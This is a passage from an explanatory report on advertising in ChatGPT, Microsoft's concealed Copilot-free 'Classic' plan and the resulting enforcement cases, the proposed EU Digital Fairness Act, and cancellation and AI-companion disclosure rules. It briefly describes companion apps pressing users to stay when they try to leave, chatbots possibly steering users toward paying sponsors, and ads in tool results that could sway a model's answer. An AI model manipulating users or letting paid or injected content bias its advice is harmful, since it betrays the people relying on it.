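### Who sees them and what they earn

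In August 2026, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which they describe as the first empirical study of advertising in a chatbot. The study used 91 simulated accounts. Lower-income users were more likely to see ads, most of which were for consumer goods, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Three of the researchers later discussed the analysis for Brookings, an American think tank (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026).

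Poorer people are also less likely to pay for an ad-free plan, so the real gap in exposure may be wider than the gap between accounts. But someone who sees more ads doesn't necessarily lose more money.

Estimates of how often advertisements appear vary with the questions people ask. Deda (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, entered 50,006 shopping questions into ChatGPT and got an advertisement for about one in four. About one in seven of those advertisements was for the wrong topic. Google's AI Mode showed advertisements slightly more often, at 29%, according to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. Evertune, another marketing firm, found an advertisement in one of every eight responses. Among American desktop users, 47% of chats about video games contained one,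 according to Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026). None of these figures is an average for everything people ask ChatGPT.

OpenAI at first required advertisers to commit at least $200,000 and quoted about $60 per 1,000 views, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. Maier and colleagues note that annualised revenue reportedly reached about $100 million within six weeks, before rising to the $3 billion of early December.

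$3 billion comes to less than $3 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. The figure is higher for those who see advertisements, because not everyone does, but it is probably still far below the $5 a month in the earlier example of a chatbot that steers its users. A provider may therefore not yet be making most of the money it could make from users' trust, and it will be more tempted to try if investors expect advertising to pay for free use.

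### Whether payment changes the answers

None of these audits reports that payment changes ChatGPT's answers. That is weak support for OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't, because counting and classifying the advertisements below an answer, as the audits did, can't show whether the answer itself changed.

Researchers could look for such a change by comparing answers from free and paid plans, or from before and after a company starts to advertise. They would need many answers because a chatbot's recommendations vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a brand of luggage in 30% of answers, and in 33% once the brand pays. A researcher would need about 3,800 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An outside researcher could afford to collect that many, but a single user could never notice the change.

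Labels below an answer also don't cover every way advertising can reach a chatbot. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies ads served by outside tools that a model uses to get information. The model reads these ads along with the data it requested, so they could affect its answer even if the chatbot's provider sold no ads.

A user could mistake a labelled advertisement for part of the chatbot's advice. The book experiment suggests that this mistake may be uncommon when the advertisement is separate from the advice. A user can also make the opposite mistake and distrust an answer that nobody paid for.

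Anthropic has tried to win users by keeping Claude free of advertising, and ran an advertising campaign to say so. According to eWeek's *The Ads Are Here*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". ChatGPT has grown from more than 800 million weekly users when its advertisements arrived to about 1.2 billion now. But it might have grown faster without them, and comparing it with Claude wouldn't isolate their effect, because the two products differ in much more than advertising. OpenAI could find out whether advertisements drive people away by comparing users who saw them with similar users who didn't, country by country, as the test spread beyond the United States.

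## Enforcement cases and proposed rules

Regulators can demand internal documents and seek penalties, while outside researchers can test an AI product but rarely see how the company decided to sell it. Authorities in Australia, Italy and Britain are now pursuing Microsoft, which added its AI assistant, Copilot, to an office software subscription that millions of people already paid for.

### How Microsoft added Copilot

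Microsoft 365 gives home users Word, Excel, cloud storage and other services for a monthly or annual fee. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced that each customer's price would rise at their next renewal. Customers could keep everything except Copilot at the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan. The annual prices, in Australian dollars, come from *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, an announcement by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC).

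| Plan | Old price, and price of Classic | Price with Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | $109 | $159 | $50 |
| Family | $139 | $179 | $40 |

Microsoft emailed some 2.7 million customers whose plans renewed automatically about the change, according to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which sets out its case for the court. In that email, which arrived at least 30 days before renewal, Microsoft told customers they would pay the new price unless they cancelled or turned off recurring billing. A second email followed seven days before renewal. Microsoft did not mention the Classic plan in either email or in the blog post that announced the change.

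To find the Classic plan, which kept Word at the old price, a customer had to open the subscriptions section of her Microsoft account and select "Cancel subscription". The next page offered her the plan.

The ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it deliberately hid the Classic plan to get more people to use Copilot, and that it knew many customers were sceptical of Copilot. Microsoft soon apologised, saying it "could have been clearer", and offered refunds to customers who switched to Classic, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Customers who ignored the offer stayed on the more expensive plan. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 refunds Australia court action* quotes the ACCC's reply that the refunds were not part of a settlement and that it was still seeking penalties.

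Microsoft has since filed a defence, which the law firm Maddocks describes in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). The company accepts that it left Classic out of the emails. It argues that Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary deal for people about to leave, and that software subscribers expect the product to change. It also points out that it described Classic in a support article and another blog post in January 2025, and that both emails told customers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions.

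Maddocks thinks these arguments will probably fail. The emails appeared to set out the customer's choices, and an ordinary reader would have concluded there were only two. A support article doesn't correct that impression for people who had no reason to look for it.

### Where the cases stand

| Country | Started | Main concern | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | October 2025 | Customers weren't told about Classic | Defence filed; no judgment as of July 2026 |
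| Italy | June 2026 | Unclear information, and a higher price by default | Under investigation |
| Britain | July 2026 | Unclear information about plans and prices before renewal | Gathering evidence; update due by the end of 2026 |

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) is concerned about the default as well as the information customers received. Microsoft appears to have moved customers to a more expensive plan unless they withdrew. The authority also suspects that the way Microsoft communicated the change unduly restricted customers' freedom of choice, which may count as an aggressive practice. The authority's announcement doesn't mention Classic.

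In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its Microsoft case on 27 July and announced it two days later. The CMA says it has made no finding (*Microsoft*, 2026). An annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The difference is also £25 for the Family plan (Bristows, *Microsoft Copilot and subscription transparency*). The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover (Slaughter and May, *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*). At the time, Microsoft said only that it was reviewing the CMA's claims (Menon, 2026, *Microsoft 365 subscription renewals may have misled consumers, UK regulator says*).

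In November 2026, Australia's Federal Court dismissed a man's claim that Microsoft had misled him in three emails. The emails were part of his correspondence with Microsoft staff about a browser-security idea (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*). The case did not concern Copilot or the Microsoft 365 plans.

### A visible price and a hidden alternative

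Hotel guests in the model of hidden charges don't see the parking fee when they book, whereas Microsoft's customers could see the new price but not the way to avoid it. The extra $50 still works like an add-on, because a customer who knew about Classic could avoid it with a few clicks. Gabaix and Laibson expect firms to hide charges that are this easy to avoid.

The curse of debiasing applies here because a rival software company would have gained little by telling people about Classic. Most of them would probably have switched to Classic instead of to the rival. In November 2024, Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer group with no software to sell, explained how to avoid the price increase. Australian customers discussed Classic online and reported it to the ACCC, which relied on their reports to discover how the cancellation pages worked.

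Unlike hotels, which use hidden charges to fund lower room rates, Microsoft kept Classic at the old price, so there is no sign of a cross-subsidy. The ACCC says customers have few substitutes for the whole package. If so, competition puts little pressure on Microsoft to return the extra revenue to customers. Not all of that revenue is profit, because Copilot costs money to run.

The problem remains even if Classic is a retention offer, because such an offer is most profitable when other customers don't know about it. Suppose 100 people subscribe to the Personal plan and none of them thinks Copilot is worth $50. At the new price of $159, 80 would pay to keep Word and 20 would cancel. If only those 20 see Classic, which costs $109, Microsoft takes in 80 × $159 + 20 × $109 = $14,900. If everyone sees it, they all switch, and Microsoft takes in 100 × $109 = $10,900.

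The example also shows a risk in requiring disclosure, because Microsoft might respond by withdrawing Classic. Without Classic, it would take in $12,720 from the 80 who stay, more than it would get by telling everyone about the plan. The 80 would still pay $159, and the other 20 would lose their software. But if half of the 80 did want Copilot at that price, telling everyone would bring in $12,900, and Microsoft would have reason to keep Classic.

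Nobody outside Microsoft knows which of these is closer to the truth. If all 2.7 million customers had annual plans, the increase would total between $108 million and $135 million a year, depending on how many had the Family plan. That is an upper limit on what annual customers overpaid in a year, because some of them wanted Copilot. iTnews cites a reported figure of up to $175 million for possible refunds. The number of people who accepted a refund would be good evidence of how many would have chosen Classic, though it would leave out people who meant to switch and never did.

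For each breach, the court can impose a penalty of $50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the benefit, it can use 30% of Microsoft's turnover during the breach instead. A penalty of three times the gain deters a company only if it thinks its chance of paying is more than one in three.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Microsoft cases rely on general laws against misleading customers, but the European Union may soon have more specific ones. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a Digital Fairness Act to tackle unfair commercial practices online (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The proposal is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council of national governments has taken a position.

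In a 2024 review of its consumer laws, the Commission estimated that unfair online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, or about €18 per person. It estimated that complying with those laws costs businesses no more than €737 million. Both figures cover online commerce in general, not AI products specifically. Some of the money consumers lose goes to firms, so the €7.9 billion isn't all a net loss to the economy.

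The central rule of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distorts what they buy. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares this with a similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers only online platforms and excludes practices that older laws already cover. The new ban would apply to any business with an online interface, so a company that makes a companion app could not avoid it by arguing that the app isn't a platform.

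The word "likely" matters for AI because it would let a regulator point to a practice's effect instead of having to prove intent. Intent would be hard to prove when a companion app responds to a goodbye by pressing the user to stay, since the company may not have planned this. The regulator would still have to show that hinting at one more thing to say is manipulation and not just lively conversation.

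A blacklist attached to the Act names designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add others without a new law, which would let it respond quickly to new tactics. This power also raises a constitutional question, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council.

The rule on personalised pricing is much narrower. It would bar a seller from using profiling to set prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The seller would not have to collect extra data to find out. The Act counts people as vulnerable because of disability, age, credulity or a misfortune serious enough to impair their judgment. This definition might include someone who believes everything a flattering chatbot tells her. It seems unlikely to include an ordinary adult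 who forgets to cancel subscriptions, even though the theory of discrimination against naive customers is mostly about such people and a company's records could easily identify them.

A similar rule would ban advertising that targets minors through profiling, or that draws on sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits any vulnerability, but the proposal leaves that out. The rule's effect on an AI provider that chooses advertisements partly from past chats would depend largely on whether a conversation about, say, insomnia counts as health data.

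The Act would also require sellers to show the real-money price of items that customers pay for with virtual currency they have bought. The rule is aimed at games. If it also applied to the credits some AI plans use, customers could see what a task costs in euros. Other parts of the proposal deal with addictive features, subscriptions and AI agents.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for infringements across much of the EU. For OpenAI, that would be about $2.4 billion at the annual rate of its third-quarter revenue. ChatGPT's advertisements were earning $3 billion a year worldwide in early December. Only part of that could come from Europe, so the maximum fine would probably exceed anything OpenAI could gain there by steering users. National authorities would have smaller powers, with maximum fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected.

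### Objections to the Act

Goodwin (2025) reports that, before the proposal appeared, sceptics warned it would duplicate existing rules without improving enforcement. The proposal partly addresses this concern, because it would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and give the Commission direct power to enforce the new rules. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog objects that businesses would have only 12 months after the law enters into force to redesign their websites and apps.

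In March 2026, 86 campaign groups and more than 100 academics called for binding rules on dark patterns and addictive design, according to MLex's *EU digital fairness law should tackle dark patterns, addictive design, groups say* (2026). In the Commission's public consultation, 72% of respondents wanted binding rules on dark patterns and 70% wanted them on addictive design, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so these figures are weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants.

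Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs predictably result from business models that depend on engagement. Their argument fits a companion app that sells advertising, but it fits a flat-fee chatbot less well because long conversations cost the provider money. A law aimed only at engagement would also fail to cover the Microsoft case, in which the company earned the same $50 whether or not the customer ever opened Copilot.

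### Rules about cancelling

In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect. The court found that the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, which the law requires for rules with an economic effect above $100 million a year. Because this objection was procedural, the FTC is free to try again.

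A 2010 federal law still gives American subscribers some protection. It requires online sellers to disclose automatic renewal terms, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025, Amazon paid $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their knowledge, as CX Today's *Microsoft Faces Legal Action After Allegedly Misleading 2.7 Million Copilot Customers* reports.

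Some states go further. Since July 2025, California has required companies to send subscribers annual reminders and to notify them before raising their price. A company may show a discount to someone cancelling online, but it must display a "click to cancel" button alongside. That would make it easier to leave, but Microsoft's other customers still would not have learned about Classic.

Similar British rules on "subscription traps" are due to take effect in spring 2027. The CMA is using existing law to examine whether Adobe unfairly bound customers with early exit fees, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*. DellaVigna and Malmendier's model predicts fees like these when customers are too optimistic about how soon they will leave.

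Cancellation rules may matter more as people start to use AI assistants. In Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market, sellers could defeat most assistants by insisting on a phone call. A right to cancel online would prevent that.

### Telling users that a companion is an AI

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during it, that they are not talking to a human. California's law followed in January 2026. It requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human, and operators must remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. This requirement serves a different purpose from the notices and needs different evidence.

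Few adults seem to mistake a chatbot for a person, which is the error the notices are meant to correct. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew that the chatbot was an AI system, and the plain label didn't make it less persuasive. Children and people in a mental health crisis may be more easily confused. Some evidence also suggests that describing language models as machines makes people less willing to rely on inconsistent answers, so a notice might help slightly even when people already know they are talking to an AI system.

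A reminder every three hours is unlikely to do much about the tactics that companion apps use when someone tries to leave. The most effective tactic kept people in the conversation for about another minute and a half, and the reminder will almost never arrive in that time. The break reminder for minors seems more promising because it comes while the user can still act on it, and it may help her notice that she has stayed longer than she planned.

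### Disclosure, defaults, design bans and price limits

Many of these laws combine several remedies, so it makes more sense to judge the individual rules than each law as a whole.

| Type of rule | Examples | Likely effect, judging by earlier trials |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | AI notices, annual reminders, naming every plan before renewal | Small, unless it tells people something new while they are choosing |
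| Default | Asking before moving someone to a higher price, virtual currencies switched off for minors | Large, including for people who pay no attention |
| Design ban | Deceptive interfaces, obstacles to cancelling online | Large for some specific designs, unknown for a general ban |
| Price limit | Limits on personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people | Large for caps on penalty fees, untested for personalised prices |

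Mentioning the Classic plan in Microsoft's emails would have had a better chance of working than most disclosures, because customers didn't know about the plan, still had time to choose, and could have followed a link straight to it. It wouldn't have helped customers who don't read such emails. Disclosure can also make people less careful, as it does in Balzer and Young's model.

Microsoft could have protected people who didn't read the emails by keeping everyone on the old plan by default and asking who wanted Copilot for another $50. American banks had to ask similarly before charging fees for exceeding a credit limit, and those fees almost disappeared. Some customers who would have liked Copilot would have missed it, but they could have added it later. However, Microsoft says it will eventually discontinue Classic, and a default can't preserve a plan that the company no longer sells. Ending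 the subscription of everyone who didn't reply would then be harsh, because people keep their documents there and would lose much more than a newspaper reader whose trial lapses.

Defaults could also help with addictive features. In the earlier example, three women each spend three hours a night with an AI companion. An optional time limit would help the one who knows she will stay too long, but the naive one wouldn't turn it on because she doesn't expect to need it. A limit that is on by default would reach both, and the woman who is happy with her three hours could switch it off. If it is too easy to switch off, though, the other two may do the same when they most need it.

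A ban on a specific design can work well where the design has a large effect, as StubHub's practice of showing fees late in the purchase did. No trial has measured the effect of a general ban on manipulation, and much will depend on enforcement. Outside researchers who can see only a chatbot's answers may need thousands of them to tell whether it favours its sponsors, while a regulator with investigative powers can ask for the operator's instructions. The regulator would learn less from those instructions if the chatbot had learned the behaviour in training.

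None of the rules described here caps what an AI provider may charge. A cap would suit charges that customers run up without noticing. The plan described earlier costs $20 a month for 100 credits and 40 cents for each extra credit. If the law limited extra credits to 20 cents, the price of the included ones, a customer who alternates between using 50 and 150 credits a month would see her average bill fall from $30 to $25. The provider might raise the monthly fee in response, though American credit card companies recovered little of what they lost when Congress limited their fees. A cap on the price of Copilot itself would be much harder to justify, because customers could see the full price before they paid and a regulator would have to decide what the assistant was worth.
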